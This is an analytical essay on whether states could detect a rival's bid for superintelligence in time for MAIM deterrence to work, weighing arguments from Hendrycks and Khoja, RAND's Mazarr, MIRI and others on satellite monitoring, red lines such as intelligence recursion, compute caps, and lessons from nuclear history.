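The deterrence proposal, MAIM, depends on states spotting a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that satellites can easily observe the large data centres such a bid would need, and that espionage would supply more detail. It recommends AI-assisted inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from consumer services. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that states cannot easily put frontier data centres underground because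 they are so large and give off so much heat.

The warning-time figures mostly support the claim that building a new 4 GW site would give a rival enough time to respond. Ten months is probably enough for a government to send spies and prepare a cyberattack. The claim is much weaker for redirected sites, where satellites show only buildings that rivals already knew about.

Three analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, objected soon after the proposal appeared, and one of them, Mazarr, restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that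 either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but in making it they concede that rivals may have poor visibility. They propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. If a state refuses and hardens its sites, they argue, its rivals will have ample evidence of its intentions.

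MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this is circular. A state needs to see the rival's project to make a credible threat, but it needs the threat to get inspections. It could threaten something other than AI projects, but MIRI warns that this kind of deterrence would be more dangerous. The objection is strongest for redirection, because the state demanding inspections has little evidence to show, and weaker for a new site, because the state could open negotiations with satellite images.

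Hendrycks and Khoja propose that sabotage be triggered by an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Even on this longer timeline, power construction would give poor warning, because AI systems doing research can run on chips that a state already has, and confirming a sign could take three to eight months.

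They also argue that a red line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold by shutting down the American grid. But an imprecise threshold is easier to enforce when both sides can see the event, as they could with a blackout. A recursion inside a working data centre may not be obvious.

MIRI would move the red line earlier, to chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing in data centres, which rivals could observe more easily. In the 5 GW case, a limit of 1 GW per site would give at least ten months' warning of a new 4 GW site. The limit would also block campuses that companies already plan, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits. A run across five existing sites would stay within the limit, so the rule would have to cover a state's total capacity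 or the links between sites.

Past nuclear programs give some reason to doubt that leaders would act on a warning. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior officials still did not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The essay predicts no comparable physical evidence when the first superintelligence appears. thezvi's blog post *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* adds that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its bomb. Its rivals had years of warning and chose not to use force.

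Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so there may be no single bid to detect. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own systems harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Resilience would reduce the harm from a missed warning. But Mazarr's measures include dispersing and concealing parts of a country's AI infrastructure, which would make the country safer from attack but make it harder for rivals to tell from outside whether it was preparing a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could read as escalation.
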